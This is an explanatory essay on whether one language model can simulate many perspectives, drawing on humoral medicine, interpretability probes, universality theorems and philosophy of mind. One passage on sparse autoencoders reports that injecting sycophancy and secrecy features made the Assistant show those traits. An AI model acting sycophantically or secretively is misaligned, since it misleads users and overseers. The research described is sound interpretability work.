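# Whether a single model can internally simulate multiple cognitive frameworks or perspectives

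## What it means for one model to simulate several perspectives

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It is trained on an enormous amount of writing by people who disagree about many subjects, including medicine and religion, and a good model can write in the manner of many of them. How it does this is an open question in AI research that also matters to psychologists and philosophers of mind. The model may hold many viewpoints or ways of thinking internally and run whichever one fits the text, or it may produce suitable text without anything inside it that corresponds to a viewpoint.

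A perspective is what a particular agent knows, believes, wants and notices, which may differ from what is true or what others believe. A cognitive framework is a way of thinking that applies to many cases, with its own concepts, rules of inference and habits of attention. For example, thousands of accountants with different perspectives share the framework of double-entry bookkeeping. A cognitive scaffold is a structure that organises thinking step by step, such as a checklist, a set of roles or a debate between agents. It can be a program outside the model that passes messages among several copies, or training can build it into the model. Scaffolds cause confusion because a debate among five copies of a model can look, from outside, like one model with five perspectives.

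### A physician who reasons by the four humours

Humoral medicine is a useful test case because it is a detailed framework that educated physicians used for well over a thousand years, and it is wrong. Galen, a Greek physician of the second century, gave it its classic form. Its main concepts, as Qatar Digital Library's *Galenic Humoral Pathology* describes them, are the body's four humours, each with a pair of qualities: blood (hot and moist), yellow bile (hot and dry), phlegm (cold and moist) and black bile (cold and dry). Its rule of inference is cure by opposites, so physicians treated heat with cold and dryness with moisture. Galen therefore recommended barley soup, which he considered cooling and moistening, for a class of "burning fevers". Its habits of attention included asking about the patient's age, home, diet and exercise, and about the season, since any of these could upset the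 balance of the humours.

A language model can do three things with this theory, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. It can state the theory. It can imitate the physician's answers, recommending barley soup for a burning fever in a grave tone. It can also apply the physician's reasoning to cases he never met and reach the conclusions he would have reached, including the mistaken ones.

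A model that prescribes barley soup may be running Galen's inferences, or it might simply have absorbed the pairing from books. A case that isn't in the books can distinguish the two. Suppose a patient who packs fish in a walk-in freezer comes home with a cough. Galen wrote nothing about freezers, but he held that winter cools and moistens the body. By his rules, years of work in a freezer should build up phlegm, and the remedy should be hot and dry. A model that runs the inferences will reach this answer, while one that has only the vocabulary may mention phlegm and then give the modern advice to rest and avoid infecting her colleagues.

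Bar Hebraeus, a Syriac writer who died in 1286, told a joke about this kind of extension, which Qatar Digital Library reprints. A physician sees a naked man running out of a public bath after the thief who stole his clothes. He stops the man and insists on bleeding him to treat his "excessive excitement". The physician extends his rule to a robbery and makes a mistake that only a humoral physician would make.

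So describing a perspective means stating facts about it, while simulating it means running a process that yields what its holder would conclude, errors included. (Psychologists have a related dispute about people, between "theory-theory", on which we predict others from general knowledge about minds, and "simulation theory", on which we use our own minds as a model of theirs.)

The hard part of simulating a past viewpoint is reproducing its errors, since a present-day model has read the refutations. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a model to behave as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on a question only through cause and effect. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found disclaimers such as "I am not familiar with *x* as of 1914" in as many as 20%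 of generated passages, depending on the model. Nobody in 1914 wrote like that. The disclaimer describes the limits of the viewpoint from outside, whereas a faithful simulation would simply lack the later knowledge. Extra training on period writing helped, but human readers could still tell the output from authentic period text.

One way to avoid the problem is to train a model that has never seen the later material. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and no training text from after 1913. The study measured how improbable 2,344 historical events dated between 1700 and 2025 were according to various models. Models trained only on old text rated events after their cutoff as less probable, while the ratings from Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model of similar size, stayed comparatively flat across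 the whole span. TypewriterLM still reflects many authors who disagree with one another, but its training limits it to what was known by 1913, so it is actually ignorant of 1950. A general model has the later knowledge in its parameters, and models like TypewriterLM are useful for checking whether it can respond as if it did not.

### In turn or at once, many or any

A model can simulate several perspectives more easily in turn than at once. It can answer as a humoral physician in one conversation and as a bacteriologist in the next without having to simulate both together. It has to simulate both at once when, for instance, it continues a scene in which they examine the same patient and each misreads the other in his own way.

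Writing ordinary fiction routinely calls for several perspectives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story completed by a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. The paper argues that writing this story requires modeling what Linda and David each believe and want, as well as the story's implied author. That may be so, but the claim is inferred from the finished story. Office betrayal is a common plot, so the text alone cannot show that the network contains two separate sets of beliefs.

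Linda's story involves theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and predict their behaviour from these. The standard test is the false-belief task, in which the test-taker must predict what someone with a false belief will do or think.

Saying that a model can simulate many perspectives is also different from saying that it can simulate any perspective. A researcher can establish the first claim by counting successes, but no number of successes establishes the second. One clear failure refutes the second claim without affecting the first. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a model as able to play "an infinity of characters", but such a model could still be unable to play most possible characters, just as an infinite set of even numbers contains no odd ones. The second claim also depends on what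 "any" covers. It is modest if it covers any viewpoint that is well documented in writing, and much bolder if it covers any viewpoint a human could hold. Whether a model can simulate any process a computer could run is a mathematical question.

### How a language model works

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model computes

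$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n),$$

a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it comes next. One run of the network from its input to this prediction is a forward pass. A program then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A page of prose takes hundreds of passes.

Nearly all current large models are transformers, a design in which the computation goes through a stack of layers. At each token position there is a long list of numbers, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. If $x_t^{(l)}$ is the list at position $t$ as it enters layer $l$, then

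$$x_t^{(l+1)} = x_t^{(l)} + f_l\big(x_1^{(l)}, \dots, x_t^{(l)}\big),$$

where $f_l$ stands for whatever that layer computes. A layer can consult earlier positions but never later ones. Anything that an early layer works out about who is speaking, and what that person believes, can reach the later layers only through these lists, which is why researchers who look for viewpoints inside a model look there.

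In pre-training, developers adjust a model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a vast quantity of text. The resulting base model has no particular character and will continue either a sermon or a flame war. In post-training, developers then train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", rewarding the responses they like and discouraging the others. The Assistant is a persona, a character with stable traits that the model can enact. Other personas may be real or fictional people.

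A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and can then read back. Reasoning models are language models that write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

A simulation could therefore happen within a single forward pass or across the text a model writes, and the two have different limits. A forward pass has the same number of layers however hard the problem is. Andreas (2022) points out in *Language Models as Agent Models* that standard methods for getting from goals to actions involve branching search and computation with no fixed bound, which a circuit of fixed depth cannot in general approximate. An inference like "phlegm is cold, so give something hot" might well fit into one pass, but a whole consultation, with a history to take and a first guess to revise, might not.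 Writing the steps down gets around this limit because each pass can continue from earlier ones. Andreas notes that these steps leave less room in the text to specify whose reasoning is being simulated. He was considering models that could take in a few thousand tokens, and this is much less of a constraint now that many can take in hundreds of thousands.

How far a written-out simulation counts as *internal* depends partly on how the word is defined. In practice, the two kinds of simulation leave different evidence. Anyone can read a chain of thought, though it may not accurately reflect the computation that produced the answer, whereas observing what happens within a single forward pass requires interpretability tools.

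### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Most probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the numbers at some position and compare it with a threshold. The researcher fits the weights on examples with known answers and tests the probe on new ones. In a study that Andreas reviews, Li and colleagues (2021) ran two language models on text adventures and simple laboratory protocols and used probes to recover the state of the objects described. The probes were up to 97% accurate, even where the text only implied the state. Such accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

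Steering means changing a network's internal activity along a chosen direction to see how its output changes. The researcher replaces the activity $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Andreas's survey also covers an early relative of this method, in which Radford and colleagues (2017) trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network indicated whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote, so in this case the representation does drive the output. The usual worry about steering is that a large enough change puts the network into a state that no real text would produce, and its behaviour in that state is weak evidence of how it normally operates.

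Both methods need a researcher who already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the first one's activity from a long dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i, \quad \text{with most } a_i = 0.$$

The directions $d_i$ are called features. Researchers name a feature after inspecting the texts on which it is active, and the name is a hypothesis. They can also steer a model by injecting features. Marks and colleagues cite 2024 work by Templeton and colleagues on features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These features were strongly active on text in which people showed those traits, and injecting them made the Assistant show the traits too.

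### Where the idea comes from

Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) is an obvious but slightly misleading precursor to the idea that one model can simulate several perspectives. Minsky, a founder of AI research, argued that a mind is a society of "agents", but these agents are not people or points of view. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, compares their scale to that of a subroutine in a computer program and warns against picturing a human community, since humans are general-purpose and the agents are narrow specialists. The theory grew partly out of work on a robot that copied towers of children's blocks, a task for which Minsky and his collaborator Seymour Papert found that no single method was enough. An unpublished 1976 draft described "sub-persons" in conversation, but also denied that any one agent has significant intelligence. The theory's closest equivalent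 to a cognitive framework is the K-line, a switch that turns on a set of agents that worked well together before and so returns the mind to an earlier way of working. Minsky's theory contributes the idea that one mind may be many processes, but whether any of those processes could amount to someone else's viewpoint is a separate question.

The modern version appeared in September 2022 in *Simulators*, an essay published online under the pseudonym janus. Janus compared a model trained purely on prediction to the laws of physics, which have no goals even though creatures with goals arise and act under them. On this view, the model is a simulator and the characters in its text are "simulacra", which can have opposed aims and any degree of competence up to the model's own. Training a model to predict better doesn't push it to predict only clever people. The essay was mostly about an idealised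 limit of training, so it is more useful as a source of hypotheses about real models than as evidence.

Three months later, Andreas made the more guarded claim that language models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced a text or the agents mentioned in it, and that these representations then shape what the model writes. In one of his examples, a version of GPT-3 had Pat the physicist predict that a bowling ball and a leaf falling in a vacuum chamber will land together. When the prompt included that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat bet on the bowling ball and then explained why Pat was wrong. The same model also produced a narrator who contradicts herself, saying that she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died and that her mother always made it for her as a child.

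Andreas also argues that if the training text comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe anything about a disputed proposition, because the beliefs belong to the writers it models. He cites a test by Lin and colleagues, built from questions that are often answered incorrectly online. With the same facts available each time, a model gave truthful answers about 38% of the time with a neutral prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Even with the professor prompt, it got 42% wrong, and Andreas describes the representations found so far as narrow and specific to particular tasks.

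The best-known analogy, from Shanahan and colleagues, is the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A human who plays fair picks the object at the start, but a chatbot asked to "think of an object" doesn't commit to one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier answers, and each one narrows the set of objects that would still fit. One can check this by asking the chatbot to reveal the object, then having it generate that same reply again. Sometimes it names a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. The network receives identical text both times, so the difference comes from the random draw of tokens.

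They suggest that characters work the same way. The model maintains a "superposition" of them, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters compatible with the conversation so far, which gradually narrows as the conversation continues. They note that a chatbot would be an exception if it wrote its object down in a hidden monologue, because it would then have committed to it. A reasoning model can do this, provided the note is still in its context when the next question comes. They use superposition to describe behaviour, and explicitly do not claim that characters are represented inside the model, in superposition or otherwise. In Marks and colleagues' persona selection model (2026), which builds on these ideas, post-training mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant.

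### Four questions for any piece of evidence

Researchers in this field tend to go from saying that a model sounds like a physician to claiming that it simulates one internally. Four questions help to keep these claims separate.

1. Does each viewpoint stay apart from the others? The humoral physician should not pick up germ theory from the bacteriologist across the room.
2. Does it give what its holder would give, errors included? Period vocabulary is not enough. He has to bleed the man from the bathhouse.
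3. Does the internal representation drive the output? A probe may find "this speaker believes in humours" in a model that writes its answer by some other route.
4. Does it extend to unfamiliar viewpoints? This is the only one of the four that bears on "any".

In a toy experiment, Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe a different set, and O-types believe everything in both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each article has a single author. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no author labels, and trained a small LSTM to predict them.

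The trained network kept the viewpoints separate. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type, and 36% only with an O-type, close to the even split in the training data. If the network had mixed the viewpoints within each article, articles that kept to one viewpoint would have been very rare. With two sets of propositions of equal size and no overlap, choosing each proposition from either set at random gives a consistent ten-proposition article about once in 512 tries.

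A linear probe on the network's activity at the fifth token of an article identified the author type with 98% accuracy. A natural benchmark is an ideal observer's belief state, the probabilities it would assign to the hidden states of a process (here, the three author types) after seeing the output so far. After five propositions, the ideal observer misidentifies the author only when an O-type has drawn all five from one set. This happens in 1 article in 48, so the observer is 97.9% accurate. This calculation again assumes that the sets are equal and separate, and that each proposition counts as one token. If those assumptions hold, the probe was about as accurate as any observer could be.

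The representation also influenced the output. When Andreas started the network with its average activity on A-type articles, the network generated A-type propositions 89% of the time.

The result provides much less evidence about errors. The model does state an A-type's false beliefs as an A-type would, but the beliefs are items on a list, and no author infers one proposition from another, so the test includes nothing like the freezer case. The test also doesn't show whether the model can simulate unfamiliar viewpoints, because it used only the three author types from training.

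## Mathematical results on what one fixed model can compute

The network in Andreas's toy experiment could continue an article by any of three types of author, all of which appeared in its training data. Theorists have asked, much more broadly, whether the right input could make a network with fixed parameters carry out any procedure at all. They have proved that, under idealised conditions, one such network can do everything a computer can. These proofs don't settle whether one model can simulate "any" perspective, mainly because someone else has to supply the procedure.

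### The universal Turing machine

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table determines what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A function is computable if some Turing machine computes it. Under the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, the computable functions include everything that a mechanical procedure can calculate. Most Turing machines do a single job, but in the 1930s Alan Turing described a universal machine that can do the job of any other. Given a tape containing a description of another machine and that machine's input, it follows the description and produces the same output. Its own rules never change, and it can have very few of them. Neary and Woods (2009)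 found a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols.

If a physician's way of reasoning is a computable function from cases to prescriptions, a universal machine can run it.

### A prompt for every computable function

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved a version of Turing's result for prompting. There is a single transformer $\Gamma$, of finite size, such that every computable function $\varphi$ has a prompt $\pi_\varphi$ with

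$$\text{readout}\big(\text{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi \cdot \text{tokenize}(x))\big) = \varphi(x)$$

for every input $x$ on which the function is defined. Here "tokenize" puts the input into the network's alphabet, "generate" lets the network write until it stops, and "readout" copies the answer from the end of what it wrote. The network is the same for every function, and each function's prompt is the same for every input, however long. Earlier theorems had built a different transformer for each function.

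The network is finite, so it can't have memorised infinitely many functions. The prompt can't list all of a function's answers, because a function can have infinitely many inputs. The conversion steps at either end can't be computing the functions either, because they take time proportional to the length of what they convert, and many functions take far longer to compute.

The prompt is a program for a machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s and a few kinds of instruction. An instruction can move a head one cell, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if a cell holds a particular symbol, or halt. Qiu and colleagues designed this machine because Turing machines can have any number of states and tapes, which makes their tables awkward to write in a fixed alphabet. For the new machine, an alphabet of 23 tokens is enough to write every program, the steps of its computation and its answer.

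Galen's cure by opposites, cut down to the single question of hot or cold, makes a very small example. Let 0 stand for cold and 1 for hot. The construction stores each bit of input in two cells, a marker followed by the bit itself, and the head starts on the marker. The program is then:

1. Move right.
2. If the cell holds 1, jump to instruction 5.
3. Write 1.
4. Halt.
5. Write 0.
6. Halt.

For a cold disease, the transformer writes tokens meaning "move right", "condition not met", "write 1" and "halt", then gives the answer, "hot". For a hot disease, it writes that the condition was met, then three plus signs for a jump of three places, then "write 0" and "halt".

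The transformer has no tape, so its chain of thought logs every instruction carried out so far, and on each forward pass the network computes from this log what the tape would now contain. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of this field, describes the usual method. The network adds up the earlier left and right moves to locate the head, finds the last time the head was at that cell, and looks up what it wrote there. The addition is difficult because attention, the operation by which a layer draws information from earlier positions, computes averages. Qiu and colleagues use layer normalisation, a step that rescales a list of numbers, to cancel the division in the average. The input is also given as a log, of an imaginary run in which the machine wrote the input onto its own tape.

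If a Turing machine computes a function in $t$ steps, the transformer needs $O(t \log t)$ written steps, meaning at most some constant times $t \log t$. The logarithm comes from simulating a machine with many tapes on a machine with two. For $t = 1{,}000$, the base-2 logarithm is about 10, so the transformer writes about 10,000 steps, ignoring the constant.

The constant is fairly large. Qiu and colleagues' recipe turns a two-tape Turing machine with 15 working states into a program of $27 \times 15 + 1 = 406$ instructions, and jumping from the end of this program back to its start takes about 400 tokens, one for each instruction passed. If each of the 10,000 steps included a jump of 100 instructions, the log would reach a million tokens.

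The main theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and attention that goes entirely to the best-matching positions. Qiu and colleagues then show that the number of bits needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the log. But by their bound, attention scores in a log of 10,000 tokens may differ by as little as $10^{-20}$, again ignoring constants. Telling them apart would take about 66 bits, while language models commonly run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

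### Programming a network through its embedding

A network's input embedding is the table that turns each token into the list of numbers entering the first layer. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) proves that, by changing only this table, one otherwise fixed network can be made to reproduce exactly the output of any transformer in a given size class, on inputs of any length. The table carries the other transformer's parameters into the network as data. The fixed parameters can all be 0s and 1s, because the layers only have to route that data to the right places.

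The fixed network doesn't have to be designed. If it is wide enough and its parameters are drawn at random, for instance from a bell curve, it is universal for the class with probability 1. Only an exact coincidence among the random numbers could prevent this, and such coincidences have probability zero. Liu and colleagues were partly following up an experiment by Zhong and Andreas (2024), who trained only the input and output tables of random transformers and found that the resulting models had many basic abilities of language models.

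The width that the construction needs grows in proportion to the number of paths information can take through a transformer's attention heads. Each layer usually has several heads, which read from earlier positions independently, and information can take a different head at every layer. With $H$ heads per layer and $L$ layers, there are $H^L$ paths, or about 8.9 trillion for 12 layers of 12 heads. Liu and colleagues also prove that any method of this kind, which copies the other transformer's attention patterns, needs a width of at least $H^{L/2}$, or about 3 million in this case. The smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, has a width of 768.

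### Existing language models

These theorems concern networks built for the proof or drawn at random. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) uses an existing model. Its starting point is that a deterministic model that reads strings of bounded length is only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Such a machine cannot, for example, check whether brackets balance when they may be nested to any depth.

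A model that reads a limited number of tokens at a time is strictly a finite automaton, but so is a laptop, and the limitation is easy to overrate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 4,096 tokens at a time, a model has about $10^{19{,}247}$ possible full-length inputs. Universal computation still requires memory that can grow without limit, which the model alone doesn't have.

Schuurmans therefore connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to an external memory. A short program fetched each prompt from the memory, gave it to the model and stored the values in the reply. The prompts encoded Neary and Woods's 15-state machine, one prompt per state. The model performed only simple conditional look-ups, and ordinary software did the rest. Schuurmans proved that the simulation was correct by checking that the model answered all 29 possible prompts correctly.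 He nonetheless describes the model's behaviour as "brittle". Other models he tried failed, and he never got reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, then that, else the other".

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) replaces the external memory with the text itself. The model reads two symbols at the front of a long string, its output goes at the far end, and the reading window moves forward by one symbol. Chatbots normally run differently, adding each new token directly after the text the model has just read. In this form, the 15-state machine becomes 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly with a single system prompt.

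The method is very slow. On a string of $n$ symbols, moving the simulated head one cell to the right takes $n(n-1)^2 + 3n$ rounds. For a string of 100 symbols, that is 980,400 calls to the model.

Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine if it generates text in the same way. A 4-gram model is a table that predicts each symbol from the three before it, a technique far older than neural language models. This should make the result for large language models less impressive, since most of the universality comes from the circulating string and a much simpler model is enough.

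### What fits into one forward pass

The simulations of Turing machines all depend on many forward passes. Liu and colleagues' network needs only one, but it reproduces only what another transformer computes in one pass. Theorists describe the limits of a single pass by comparing it with a circuit, a network of simple gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Gates may have any number of inputs. As the input to the circuit gets longer, the number of gates may grow as a fixed power of its length, but the depth stays the same.

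Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer which writes no intermediate text stays within TC0 if its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The proof replaces each layer with a shallow circuit, which uses majority gates to compute attention's averages, and stacks the circuits. The total depth is fixed because the number of layers is fixed.

TC0 is a large class of problems that includes multiplying long numbers. Most theorists believe it excludes many problems in which each step needs the previous step's result, but nobody has proved this. It is still unknown whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. So the usual claim that one forward pass can't do long serial reasoning depends on a widely held conjecture.

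Liu and colleagues use a task in their experiments that involves following a chain of hops through a string. In the string *aabccabca*, the last letter is *a*, and the most recent earlier *a* has a *b* after it. The most recent *b* before that one has a *c* after it, so the answer after two hops is *c*. Liu and colleagues cite a result that, under a standard conjecture, the number of layers needed for $k$ hops grows with $\log k$. If so, doubling the length of the chain requires only a few extra layers, but a network with a fixed number of layers can't follow chains beyond some length.

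These results describe how difficulty grows with problem size. They don't establish whether a particular model can solve a particular problem, so they don't rule out a model making a short inference, such as the one from phlegm to a hot remedy, in a single pass.

Writing tokens raises the limit, but only if the model writes enough of them. For an input of length $n$, the main results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect are:

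| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC0 |
| A fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The entries depend on details of attention and precision. The polynomial-time result assumes an idealised form of attention, but the result in the last row no longer does. The survey cites a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that uses softmax attention, as real models do, and precision that grows only logarithmically.

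### Reasoning without writing

A model can also take more steps without writing any words, through latent reasoning. In Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", the network's final list of numbers becomes its next input, with no token chosen in between. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly over the whole sequence.

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, treat a computation as a graph in which each node is a small operation on the results of earlier nodes. They prove that a chain of thought can carry out the computation in a number of steps proportional to the number of nodes, while latent reasoning needs only a number proportional to the length of the longest path through the graph. For example, a knockout tournament with 1,024 players has 1,023 matches but only ten rounds. A chain of thought would write out the matches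 one at a time, whereas latent reasoning could do a whole round at once. If each operation depends on the one before it, latent reasoning saves no steps.

The saving arises because a token records only one result, while a list of numbers can hold many if it is long enough. In Xu and Sato's construction, the network grows with the number of nodes, and they allow a different network for each input length.

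They also prove that for short computations, where the number of steps is a fixed power of $\log n$, latent reasoning can solve problems that a chain of thought of the same length can't, unless circuit classes that theorists believe to be different turn out to be equal. Chain of thought has the advantage on some tasks that involve chance. Because it draws its tokens at random, it can approximately sample from some probability distributions that deterministic latent reasoning can't.

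Xu and Sato credit Zhu and colleagues and Gozeten and colleagues (both 2025) with showing that Coconut can explore several candidate paths through a graph simultaneously. This is the closest formal result to the physician and the bacteriologist examining one patient at the same time. Different nodes in Xu and Sato's graphs may perform different operations, so the mathematics would allow one branch to follow Galen's rules and another to follow germ theory. However, the paths in a search are candidate answers to one problem under one set of rules, which is much less than two viewpoints. The proofs also concern networks that reserve space for each result, and experiments are needed to determine whether training produces anything similar.

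### From computable functions to perspectives

Fixed parameters don't in themselves limit a network to a fixed set of perspectives, because the input can supply new procedures. Frozen parameters are therefore not enough reason to claim that a single model could never run many frameworks. It is tempting to go further and argue that one transformer can simulate any perspective, because a perspective is a kind of computation and one transformer can perform any computation.

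The argument is much weaker when applied to actual language models, partly because it assumes that the framework is computable and that somebody can write it down as a program. Whether all human thinking is computable is disputed, but writing the program is the more immediate obstacle. Cure by opposites took six lines, but Galen's habits of attention would take many more. He had to decide which complaints mattered and how to weigh a patient's age against the season, and his books don't reduce these decisions to rules. Anyone who wrote the full program would have done nearly all the work of simulating Galen. A laptop could then run it, but this wouldn't show that the laptop can take Galen's point of view.

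The program also has to fit in the model's context. A million-token log for 1,000 steps of computation would strain or exceed the context of most models, and a consultation might take far more than 1,000 steps.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists for Qiu and colleagues' purpose-built network, where the prompt is a compiled program written in an alphabet of 23 tokens. Someone who wants a model to reason as a humoral physician would instead type something like "answer as Galen would", and the theorem does not establish whether a trained model will run a framework described in English. The Gemini result does concern a trained model, but the researchers spelled out all 2,027 rules in the prompt.

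The theorems also avoid the problem of later knowledge leaking into a past viewpoint. Qiu and colleagues' network contains no medical knowledge, so if the program outputs bleeding as the treatment, the network always will too.

The results on random networks are the best reason not to read much into expressive power. If being able to express a perspective were enough to have it, a sufficiently wide random network would already have every perspective that any transformer in its class could have, before any training. So would a table of four-symbol sequences, with the right way of generating text. Since random networks share this expressive power with trained models, it can't explain why some trained models are good at playing physicians.

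Liu and colleagues' experiments provide some direct evidence on what training finds, which is a separate question from what a network can compute. They froze their universal networks and trained only the input and output tables. On the hopping task, the attention-only networks that the main theorem covers scored between 29% and 39%, where guessing would score 20%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training, since in their view the networks have the capacity. Training all the parameters didn't reliably help. A fully trained attention-only network scored 99.5% on three hops but only 8.4% on one hop, which is worse than guessing.

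Scores rose sharply when Liu and colleagues added two standard components, residual connections (which add each layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation. The hand-designed network reached 100% at every number of hops from one to four, and the random networks averaged between 85.7% and 96.1%. But the universality proof does not cover standard layer normalisation with learned settings. Training therefore worked well only on networks outside the proof, so a theorem about what a network can express is a poor guide to what it will learn.

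## Philosophical arguments about representing and having a perspective

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, a laptop running a complete program of Galen's reasoning would lack that Galen had. Many of their arguments predate language models by decades, and some apply better to a chatbot playing a physician than to the machines of the time.

### The right answers from the wrong process

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject but has "the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which the machine's replies make sense, so a programmer has already thought of every clever remark it makes. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the person's next sentence,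 it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

Block adds that the programmers could choose each line by using a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out what she would say. The machine would then imitate her perspective perfectly, including her mistakes. If simulating a perspective means running a process that yields what its holder would conclude, the machine would count as simulating hers, since looking up a line is also a process. The natural response is that the programmers simulated Aunt Bertha and the machine only replays the results, because a process that simulates her has to work out her conclusions from what she believes.

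Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He imagines Martians who behave just as we do but process information very differently, perhaps by translating every English sentence into logical notation before reasoning about it. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. On his view, then, some kinds of processing rule out intelligence, but an intelligent system need not process information as we do, so a transformer is not disqualified merely because it is unlike a brain.

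The best reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. He considers this objection himself, estimating that there are $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If $10^{15}$ of them make sense (a figure he admits is arbitrary), a conversation of 100 sentences has $10^{1500}$ possible versions. Block answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because his target is a definition of intelligence. That is fair, but anyone studying a real model can still use the objection. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each stores about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, so it can't contain a list of that size. If it answers well across a wide range of new cases, something much more compact than a list must be generating the answers.

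A model playing Galen could still fall far short of his reasoning. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines that looked for keywords. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. A model playing Galen might use a similar trick, such as prescribing something hot whenever a case mentions cold. The case of the fish packer in the freezer would not expose the trick, because cure by opposites also calls for heat there. A patient with a burning fever in the cold of midwinter might expose it, because the trick would prescribe something hot while cure by opposites calls for cooling the fever.

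### What would count as the same process

Block doesn't say much about what the right process would be. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a demanding standard, strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also go through the same steps, built from the same basic operations. Pylyshyn calls a system's set of basic operations its functional architecture. He points out in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998) that a computer does arithmetic in binary, unlike the method children learn at school, so getting the same sums right doesn't make it a model of how a child does arithmetic.

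Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition*, discusses how to find out which steps a person takes. Researchers can ask people to think aloud, track their eye movements, time them on each problem or study their mistakes. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton explained children's apparently random subtraction errors by positing detailed faulty rules. For example, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 26 to 52 − 38. Many methods could produce the right answer, 14, but a consistent pattern of wrong answers narrows the possibilities considerably. Galen's mistakes are useful for the same reason.

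Pylyshyn's class notes also describe a box that sends English in Morse code as electrical pulses. A double pulse usually comes before a single one, but the order reverses after one particular signal because of the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sends French instead, the pattern disappears, although the wiring is the same. Prompting a model to play a different physician similarly changes the beliefs and rules but not the network. A mistake that persists through every such change probably comes from the network rather than from any of the physicians.

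In Pylyshyn's account, an architecture runs an algorithm directly only if it has a basic operation for each step. Otherwise it has to emulate a second machine that has those operations, and he attributes the algorithm to the emulated machine. Qiu and colleagues' universal transformer emulates a two-tape machine in this way. So a model could run a physician's reasoning without that being the model's own way of reasoning.

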